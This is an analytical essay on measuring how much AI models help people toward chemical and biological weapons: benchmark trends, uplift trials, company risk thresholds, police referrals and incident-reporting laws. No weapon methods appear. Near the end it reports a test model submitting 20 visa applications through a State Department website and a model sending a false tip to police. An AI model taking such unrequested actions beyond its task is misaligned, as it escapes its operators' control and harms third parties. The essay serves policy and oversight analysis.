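Specialists write difficult questions, and other experts answer them to provide a human comparison. Testers then put the same questions to each new model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, has some of the longest public trends from such tests, covering models released from 2022 to October 2025. The institute's biology and chemistry sets each contain more than 280 open-ended questions, which it keeps private.

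| Skill | Human comparison | What models achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Answering biology questions | Experts scored 38% | Passed the experts in early 2024; up to 60% above them in 2025 |
| Answering chemistry questions | Experts scored 48% | Behind biology in 2025 but catching up quickly |
| Writing laboratory instructions | An expert needs several hours | First feasible instructions in late 2024 |
| Advising on experiments that went wrong | Experts scored 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Passed the experts in mid-2024; almost 90% above them in 2025 |
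| Giving such advice from photographs | Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Passed the experts in mid-2025 |

The percentages in the last column are relative. A biology score 60% above 38% is about 61%, so even the best models got many questions wrong. AI models graded the written instructions and the advice, although the institute had some of the instructions tested in a laboratory.

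Question sets become less informative as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical method to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It finds that many questions no longer provide useful information and that recent gains are concentrated in the hard questions. When scores level off, analysts should therefore check whether models have stopped improving or the test has run out of hard questions.

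OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that tests built from charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory results. The November 2026 announcement introduced 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data.

A model's score also doesn't show how much the model would help a user. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 people with little biology experience on problems from eight test sets. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

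The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one virology test, experts averaged 22% and novices with AI 28%, while recent models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A monitor who took the model's score as the user's would have overestimated these novices' scores by about a factor of two.

### Plans on paper

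Testers can also ask people to write a plan and have experts mark it against a list of the steps it should contain. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other companies it examined.

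Tests with groups this small can detect only very large effects. If three of nine people succeeded with the internet and six of nine with AI, the success rate would be twice as high with AI, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 17% of the time.

In a more precise result, the UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set of instructions for a virology procedure, compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rose by a smaller factor than the odds. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded (odds of one to four), odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

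In November 2026, Reflection AI reported a written-plan trial comparing its open-weight model Beam with Kimi K3. Novices had five hours to write a plan using only the model assigned to them, and graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. The company acknowledges that the trial was small, had a significant outlier, and did not produce statistically significant results. It still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift.

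That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. A comparison between two AI models can show whether one helps more than the other, but measuring uplift requires a group that uses neither. The small sample also makes it hard to distinguish no effect from a moderate one. The trial is more useful for estimating the added risk of releasing Beam when Kimi K3 is already available, which was its stated purpose.

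### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on tasks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and received safety training but no technical instruction.

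The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured what the models could add without that safeguard. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. They also tended to get further through the intermediate steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

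The researchers had expected far more people to finish, planning the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would complete the sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 experts in biosecurity or virology and 30 people with strong forecasting records before the results were known. The forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. AI models' test scores may help explain such expectations. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

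### What the null result excludes

The trial had only nine completions, so its estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI cutting the rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

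The trial excludes very large effects. Four of 77 people completed the work, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, well below the 40.4% the researchers had planned for. These models therefore did not enable most novices to do the work, even with a laboratory and eight weeks to use it.

A doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would still matter if many people tried, because it would mean 66 more successes per 1,000 attempts. A new trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

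Hong and colleagues got more information from their data by combining all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. Because the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with AI having no effect or making success less likely. The researchers did not plan this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. For the whole core sequence, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

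Participants in the trial didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Their success rates are therefore probably higher than novices would achieve outside the trial. But a determined attacker could spend more than eight weeks, find a human helper or learn to use AI more skilfully. The models have also improved since August 2025.

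### Was the obstacle skill or bad advice?

The low completion rates seemed to support the view that the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video demonstrates a technique better than text does.

In November 2026, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), gave another explanation. It studied conversations and notebooks from one task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method on a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed during the practical work.

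The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. With better advice, the success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). However, those 29 may also have been more capable, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice.

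Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI models had often given incorrect advice, and that 2026 models avoid several of those mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. This is a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but people who get correct advice on a computer-based step still have to do the practical work. Only another trial can show how many more of them would finish.

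*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more broadly that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult. But few completed the whole sequence, and making a weapon takes far more than one basic skill.

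Newer laboratory work provides less evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had an AI model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But heavier use may not have caused the success, because persistent people may both ask more questions and finish more tasks. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier AI use and success at growing cells. Reflection AI says its laboratory trials are at an early stage. As of November 2026, there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

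### What triggers a capability threshold

Companies use test results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI first applied this level to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, as a precaution. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide.

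Anthropic had taken a similar step two months earlier. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company considered written plans, expert questioning and several question sets, and could not rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

When a company treats a model as having reached a risk threshold because it can't rule that out, this is weak evidence of a sudden change in ability. The company may be unable to rule it out because its old tests have become too easy, not because the latest model is much better than the one before. Ratings can also fall, as OpenAI's rating of GPT-5 reportedly did within months of its release.

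Anthropic's 2026 system cards use two thresholds: CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 for help with new ones. The company treats its strongest recent models as having CB-1 capabilities. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed CB-1 because it could provide "specific, actionable information" that might save even experts time.

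For CB-2, Anthropic relies more on people who work with the model. *CB Threat Models*, from the same set of notes, describes expert questioning and a trial in which participants planned a catastrophic biological scenario. No participant produced a plan that graders judged both credible to carry out and greatly improved by the model. The model tended to make plans too complicated and could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones.

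In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic again applied CB-1 but not CB-2, this time to Claude Opus 5. An analyst who recorded only these yes-or-no decisions would see no change between models and miss the company's growing doubt.

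The definition has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from a policy-tracking service, reports that CB-2 used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The newer wording covers models that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but replacing a leading specialist sounds harder than helping an expert team, so a model that falls below the new threshold might still meet the old one.

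Anthropic makes these decisions itself, and outsiders can usually check only what it publishes. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, noted that the company depends on tests run by people. These tests are slow to repeat, and outsiders can't rerun an expert's judgment as easily as a question set.

Governments could do more of the testing. The Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The money could pay for larger trials than companies have run so far, but the lab would need firm rules on publication if it tested its funders' models.

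### When two results can be compared

Different companies' scores on a biology test with the same name may not be comparable. If one company reports a score of 62% and another reports 70%, the second model may be better at biology, or its developer may have used fewer questions, allowed more attempts or switched off the safeguards. The question format can differ too. For its report on o3, OpenAI changed a published set of laboratory questions from multiple-choice to open-ended, which made the test harder.

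*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that would make such differences visible. Twenty-three experts from government, universities, companies and civil society advised on it. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how the test was built and graded, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people performed, and how the company interpreted the result. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

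Under STREAM, reports should include several of the facts a reader needs to judge whether two results are comparable, though STREAM does not certify that they are. Both reports should state which questions the testers used, the answer format and the grading method. They should also give the exact model version, the active safeguards, the prompting methods and tools, and the number of runs, with a measure of uncertainty. If the reports compare models with people, they should describe those people and their working conditions, because "above expert level" could mean better than specialists who had a full day or better than recent graduates who had 15 minutes.

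A company should also state which scores would count as evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In one of the standard's invented examples, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, while a higher score only means that the model needs more testing. If a company picks the cut-off after seeing the result, it can more easily explain away a worrying score.

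Some details are too dangerous to publish. A company can still get credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them.

The standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test or the safety of the model. A badly designed test could get full marks if the company described it completely. The first version applies mainly to question sets and similar benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance on problems specific to laboratory trials, such as participants dropping out.

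### From a model's ability to someone's success

Even a perfectly reported test measures only what a model can do, and not how far know-how has spread. A model's new ability leads to an additional attack only if someone with harmful intent uses the model, gets correct help and succeeds where they would otherwise have failed.

Suppose 1,000 people seriously want a biological weapon. Of these, 400 consult a capable model, and 250 get accurate help. Each of the 250 would have a one in 1,000 chance of success without AI, and the model's help multiplies that chance by 1.4. The expected number of additional successes is 0.1 (250 × 0.0004). If a new model doubles the test score but none of these numbers change, the expected number stays at 0.1. If better advice multiplies each person's chance by five instead of 1.4, the expected number rises to 1.

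Tests can estimate only part of this calculation. Trials can estimate the multiplier, and tests of safeguards can suggest how many people would get an answer. In the computer-based study of novices, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting relevant information despite the safeguards, but they were volunteers who, unlike plotters, were not trying to avoid notice. No test can show how many people want a weapon or whether news about AI might encourage more of them to try.

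When investigators examine a new case, they can still use test results to decide which of the steps that stopped earlier plotters to check first. They would need separate evidence to show that AI had made the difference.

The calculation also depends on who uses the model. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Suppose 20 of the 250 people have such training and a 5% chance of success without AI. If AI multiplied their chance by 1.4, it would add 0.4 expected successes, about four times as many as it would add among the other 230 people combined. The trial by Hong and colleagues recruited only people with minimal laboratory experience, so it can't show how much AI would help the trained group.

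## When should a warning sign be reported, and to whom?

A company that finds a user seeking help with a weapon can make three kinds of report. It can send the police an urgent referral about a person who may be about to hurt someone. It can send a regulator an incident notice when a model or its safeguards have failed. It can also publish regular statistics for the public on how much misuse it is finding. One conversation can lead to all three, but each requires different information and has its own threshold for reporting.

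The police need to identify the person and judge the danger, so a referral should contain the account details, the relevant messages and the model's replies, the reviewers' reasons for concern, and a contact at the company who can answer questions. OpenAI left out the model's replies in the Brazilian case described earlier.

A regulator needs to know which model and safeguard failed, when the company noticed, whether other users received similar answers, how accurate an expert judged those answers to be, and what the company has changed since. It usually doesn't need the user's name. The company can send the dangerous text separately to the few officials who need to read it.

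Referral statistics contain no individual cases, but they are hard to interpret unless the company also publishes how many people used the service, how many its software flagged, how many its staff reviewed and how many it banned.

### OpenAI's standard for contacting the police

OpenAI's referral standard is the best documented. In August 2025, the company disclosed that its reviewers could report "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" to the police, according to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*. It did not refer users who threatened to harm only themselves, to respect their privacy.

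In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in Canada who had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees examined the messages, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. OpenAI's leaders banned the account but didn't report it. On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. The police identified Van Rootselaar, who also died, as the suspect. OpenAI later explained in a letter to a Canadian minister that it had not found "credible and imminent planning" at the time of the review.

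OpenAI's staff had already disagreed about the general standard for reporting. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, they reviewed about ten cases to decide what the company should report. Investigators wanted to contact the police far more often than the usual 15 to 30 times a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company pointed to the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family.

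After the shooting, OpenAI loosened its criteria so that reviewers can refer a case even if the user has not revealed the target, means and timing of an attack. *OpenAI bows to Canadian pressure over Tumbler Ridge shooting failures* (2026) reports that the company would refer the banned account if it discovered it today. OpenAI also promised the Canadian police a direct contact and said it would get better at recognising banned users who return. The suspect had opened a second account, according to the headline of Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*.

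The published wording has changed much less than the criteria, so an outsider who compared only the published standards from 2025 and 2026 could easily miss that reviewers now need less evidence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* still describes the test as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". When a case shows signs of serious harm, staff investigate it in more detail and assess the risk using structured criteria, with mental health experts helping on difficult cases.

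"Imminent" is an awkward test for chemical and biological weapons. A threat to shoot classmates tomorrow clearly meets it, but someone who spends months learning to make a toxin may not meet it until the work is nearly finished. OpenAI expects biological misuse to take weeks or months. The ChatGPT user who asked about ricin and then reportedly mentioned wanting to kill his parents had named a means and two targets, but OpenAI suspended him without telling the authorities. For slow plots, a better test would be whether the person has expressed an intention to hurt people and has taken a step beyond asking questions, such as trying to obtain materials. A reviewer could then refer a serious case without guessing when an attack would happen.

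Other companies have published less. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic voluntarily told the police about two Claude conversations within six weeks but has not published a threshold for doing so. One of the users had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa is a commentator writing on his own website, so these details are less certain than OpenAI's statements about itself.

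### What happened after the police were told

In a case involving a woman in Florida, a referral worked much as OpenAI intends. A 25-year-old man threatened in conversations with ChatGPT to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's software detected the threats, an employee reviewed them, and the company told the FBI, which informed investigators in Palm Beach. A court gave the man eight years' probation, barred him from contacting her or owning firearms, and ordered him to wear an electronic tag for two years. This account comes from *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life that relays reporting by the German newspaper Bild.

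The outcomes are less clear in the Brazilian case and in the alleged bomb plot in Lahore, where the police found no explosives. In each case, the referral may have prevented violence, or the police may have detained someone who would never have acted. A company that counted all three referrals as prevented attacks would be overstating what is known.

None of the three cases is known to involve chemical or biological weapons. The Brazilian one comes closest, because of the man's alleged searches about ricin. Unless a laboratory identifies the substances from his home as toxic, a database should record the case as a threat of violence with an alleged interest in a toxin. The Florida case belongs under stalking and threats, and the Lahore case under explosives.

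Newspapers are more likely to report an arrest than a visit in which officers find no danger. Only the companies and the police could supply the cases that newspapers miss. A company could ask the police what became of its referrals, compare the outcomes with its reviewers' reasons for referring them, and learn which warning signs had been reliable. The police may refuse to answer while an investigation is open, but they could send yearly totals.

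### What a count of referrals leaves out

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, at least 26 times as many as the 15 to 30 a year it reportedly made before. The looser criteria could account for most of the increase, but more users, better detection and a real rise in threats could each have contributed too.

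Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for that number. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company also gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the referrals involved a chemical or biological weapon.

An example shows what the missing figures would add. The company in the earlier calculation of false flags has 1 billion users, 1,000 of them serious. Suppose it bans everyone still flagged after its second review, and refers 60 of them to the police one year and 240 the next. The table compares two possible reasons for the increase.

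| | First year | Second year, if the company loosens its referral standard | Second year, if the number of serious users quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Users flagged and reviewed | 100,900 | 100,900 | 103,600 |
| Users banned | 1,810 | 1,810 | 4,240 |
| Users referred | 60 | 240 | 240 |

The referrals are identical in both versions of the second year, but the bans differ. If the company published only referrals, readers could not tell a change in its own policy from a fourfold increase in danger. They could if it published all four rows and had not changed its classifier or its rules on bans.

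*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI plans to publish regular figures in a Community Safety Report from early 2027. The first edition could include the figures for 2025 and early 2026 and the date the criteria changed. Without the earlier figures, the series would begin after the change and nobody could measure its effect. OpenAI is also limiting what ChatGPT will explain about past mass attacks and plans to let it end conversations that dwell on violence. Both changes could reduce the number of conversations that reviewers consider worth reporting.

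The most useful addition to a company's published referral figures, for tracking know-how, would be a breakdown by type of weapon. The numbers for biological weapons may be so small that a figure for one country and one quarter would identify a suspect. A company could avoid this by publishing yearly worldwide totals, or by writing "fewer than five" instead of an exact number. It should also count the referrals it made on its own initiative separately from its answers to police requests, since the number of answers depends on how many suspects the police already had.

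### Which laws require an incident notice?

Laws on AI incidents mostly cover model failures, which they define differently. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its final text largely follows California's definitions. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for companies that have signed it.

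CNA reported that, in mid-September 2026, the United States had no general federal duty to report warning signs. Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create one. If Congress hasn't passed them when its term ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their supporters will have to introduce them again.

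One example shows how much the rules differ. A man asks a chatbot how to make a toxin. The safeguards fail, and the chatbot gives him an answer that an expert would consider usable. A reviewer finds the conversation three days later and bans him. He never makes anything, and nobody is hurt.

| Law or bill | Main trigger | Deadline and recipient | Status | Report required in the example? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
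| California SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of stolen weights, loss of control or deception by a model | 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to the police or another authority, if an incident puts lives at imminent risk | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | In force from 1 January 2027 | No |
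| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and some other harms | Without undue delay, to the EU's AI Office; under the code, 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health | In force; the code is voluntary | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities and behaviour, including near misses | 7 days or less, to the Secretary of Commerce | Bill introduced in June 2026 | Probably |
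| FRONTIER Act | Harm from a catastrophic risk, compromised weights, loss of control or deception by a model | 72 hours, to the Commerce Department; 24 hours, to the police, if an incident puts lives at imminent risk | Bill introduced in July 2026 | No |

California's law and the FRONTIER Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Neither would necessarily require a notice even if the man had used the answer to poison his family. The FRONTIER Act also excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, so a company could argue that its chatbot had only repeated a textbook.

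In both texts, the 24-hour duty to contact the police applies only to a critical safety incident, the category that also triggers the ordinary notice. A user who threatens to poison one person may be an imminent danger to life without having caused such an incident. A company that called the police about him would then be following its own policy rather than this duty.

European law may go further for urgent referrals. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly when they learn of information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty applies however many people are at risk. But lawmakers wrote it for services that store users' content, and how far it covers chatbot conversations is unsettled.

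The EU AI Act's rule on serious incidents applies only when there is actual harm, so it doesn't cover the example. A company that has signed the code may still have to update the risk report it gives the AI Office if the failure seriously undermines its argument that the model is safe. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 came closer to covering the example, because it included critical failures of a developer's controls when they showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final text replaced that approach with California's.

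Only the AI Incident Reporting Act would probably require a report. It covers capabilities that could materially help people develop, acquire or use a chemical or biological weapon when they otherwise couldn't, if the risk to national security or public safety is serious. The usable answer could be evidence that a model has such a capability. The bill also covers near misses, where serious harm was reasonably likely and only circumstances unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. One of its examples is a user who lacked the capability or intent to go further.

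Whether the company had to report would still depend on why nothing happened. If the man gave up because he couldn't do the laboratory work, the near-miss clause would probably apply. If losing his account stopped him, that clause would not apply, because the company's own controls had worked, but the clause on capabilities might. If the answer added nothing to what he could have found in a library, the company would probably have nothing to report.

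The bill is less clear about whether a company must report the same capability more than once. Unlike a theft, a model's capability doesn't "occur" on a particular day. A company that has already told the Commerce Department that its model can help people make a toxin might need to send a new notice for every later conversation. The department could settle this in the guidelines that the bill requires it to write. Officials would learn more from one notice per safeguard failure, with the number of users affected, than from hundreds of nearly identical notices.

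### The White House's demand of October 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The department processed none of them. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials responsible for AI policy, responded by declaring that AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents.

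The task force considers AI incident reporting a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to an Axios report cited by Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. But the task force's statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. The task force then held its first formal meeting on 15 October and discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It assigned Emil Michael, a defence official, to build a system for reporting breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The group is supposed to settle the government's approach by mid-February 2027, when its 120 days end.

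On 3 December, officials met companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set for hiring auditors, adopting internal controls and convening board committees, but mentions no rule on reporting incidents. The October demand is therefore better described as strong political pressure than as a regulation. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may well comply, but a court would have little to enforce. It is unclear whether the man's conversation would qualify. It might if he had used a jailbreak, since jailbreaks are among the problems the new system should cover.

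Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance the day after the meeting. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that it covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. The guidance excludes actions caused mainly by someone manipulating the system. The chatbot in the example did what a user asked, so the guidance would not cover it. Much of the recent American effort on incident reporting concerns AI systems that misbehave by themselves, and a reporting system built for those cases could easily overlook people who misuse an AI that follows their instructions.

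Short deadlines can also make reporting look faster than it is. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Under a 72-hour rule that starts when the company learns of an incident, the two months before detection would not have counted. Every notice should therefore give the dates of the event, its discovery and the report, so that a regulator can see which delay was longer.

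### Lower thresholds and their costs

The Tumbler Ridge case is the strongest argument for reporting earlier. Some of the company's employees thought the messages might point to real violence. The police already knew the suspect, having visited the home several times over mental health concerns and once temporarily removed firearms. A referral could have connected the messages with what the police knew, which neither side could have done alone, but nobody can show that it would have prevented the attack.

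A law could take the reporting decision away from executives who worry about their company's reputation. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article, proposes requiring providers to report serious threats. It recommends that experts screen the conversations first, to address privacy concerns and the danger that a police visit will frighten someone who has broken no law and end in violence. It also acknowledges that the duty might not have resolved a case like Tumbler Ridge, where there was not clearly a credible threat of imminent harm.

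Expert screening keeps most of the innocent people flagged by the software out of police files. In the example with 1,000 serious users, referring everyone left after the second review would give the police 810 serious people and about 1,000 others. Referring everyone the software flagged would add only 90 serious people and 99,000 others, or 1,100 innocent people for each additional serious one. If the police spent 40 hours on each extra referral, they would need about 2,200 more officers. In practice they would spend far less time on each, and might miss the cases that deserved 40 hours.

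Wrongful suspicion can do lasting damage even if no charge follows. A graduate student questioned by police about toxins could lose a visa, a job or access to a laboratory. Biologists who heard of such a case might stop asking legitimate questions, or switch to an open-weight model on their own computers. The provider would then be unable to monitor some users, and its flags would be harder to compare with those of earlier years. People troubled by violent thoughts might also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

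These harms fall mainly on people whom a company names to the police. An incident notice without names does much less harm to privacy, so its threshold can be lower. A sensible rule would require a notice whenever experts judge that a model gave a member of the public meaningful help towards a chemical or biological weapon, even if nobody was hurt. Most such users would never be referred to the police. The threshold for a referral would stay high and depend on evidence about the person.

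The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government, also limits how a reporting duty can work in the United States. If the law forces a company to search its customers' messages, courts may treat the company as the government's agent, and a defendant could then ask the court to exclude the evidence. The federal law on child sexual abuse material avoids much of this problem by requiring providers to report what they find but not to look for it. Under a similar law on weapons, a company could avoid having anything to report by not looking.

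Incident notices create a different legal risk for the companies that write them. Hoefer observes that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. The AI Incident Reporting Act would bar the use of a report as evidence against the company that submitted it. It would also stop governments from using the information to regulate the company, except to address a public safety risk or enforce the reporting duty itself. The first protection seems a reasonable way to encourage candour, especially since people could still sue using evidence obtained independently. The second is harder to justify, because a regulator that learned of a repeated failure might have to ignore it when writing ordinary safety rules.

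### Sharing warnings between companies

Slides from a government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish a formal report to an authority from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Companies need this exchange because a person banned by one company can open an account with another the same day. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards also often works on others, and the next company may have only hours to prepare.

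Sharing information about a safeguard failure raises few privacy problems, because a company can describe the type of jailbreak, the subject area and the remedy without mentioning the user. It should restrict the details to security staff, because details that help a competitor fix a weakness can also help an attacker exploit it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body mentioned earlier, have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats in this way.

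Sharing the names of users is much harder to justify. Technology companies already do something similar through Lantern, a programme for exchanging signals about accounts that break their rules on child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* cites Lantern in arguing that this work requires coordination among many organisations. But a question about a toxin is usually legal to ask, and companies can't recognise it by a digital fingerprint as they can a known illegal image, which is usually a crime to possess.

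Sharing names would also spread mistakes. If the company in the example gave its competitors the names of all 1,810 banned users, about 1,000 harmless people could lose access to every major chatbot, without a court's involvement and perhaps without an explanation. A safer rule would let companies share a person's identity only when the case also meets the standard for a police referral. The police could then ask other providers to preserve their records, and could get a warrant to read them. This is slower than a shared blacklist, but a judge would check the evidence before anyone searched a second set of conversations.

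Even limited sharing could improve the statistics. If three companies each refer the same man, their published totals count him three times. A trusted intermediary could compare coded versions of the users' details, remove the duplicates and publish only the corrected total. The coding method would have to be secret, because anyone who knew it could run a list of email addresses through it and find out which belonged to referred users.

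### Who could hold the records?

AI providers already hold the conversations, so leaving them there creates no new database for someone to steal. But a provider has a reason to hide its failures and may delete evidence before anyone asks for it. A police database would help investigations, but it would contain many people who had done nothing wrong, and officers might search it for unrelated purposes. A regulator could compare failures across companies, though companies may tell it less if it can also fine them.

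Aviation offers a model for the incident notices. Since the 1970s, the US space agency NASA has run a system in which pilots and others report near misses. NASA removes the names before sharing the lessons, and it has no power to punish anyone. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, pays for the system and generally agrees not to penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly. The system works partly because pilots have an interest in each other's safety. AI companies are competitors, so under a purely voluntary system they might submit only the reports that make them look careful.

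The two American bills treat confidentiality differently. The AI Incident Reporting Act would exempt reports from freedom of information requests but let the Commerce Department share them with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to staff who need the information, though state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports. It would also let members of the public report incidents confidentially, which could reveal cases that a company preferred to keep quiet. From 2028, Congress would receive a yearly summary covering only critical safety incidents, with identifying details removed. Neither bill requires companies to publish their flags, bans or referrals.

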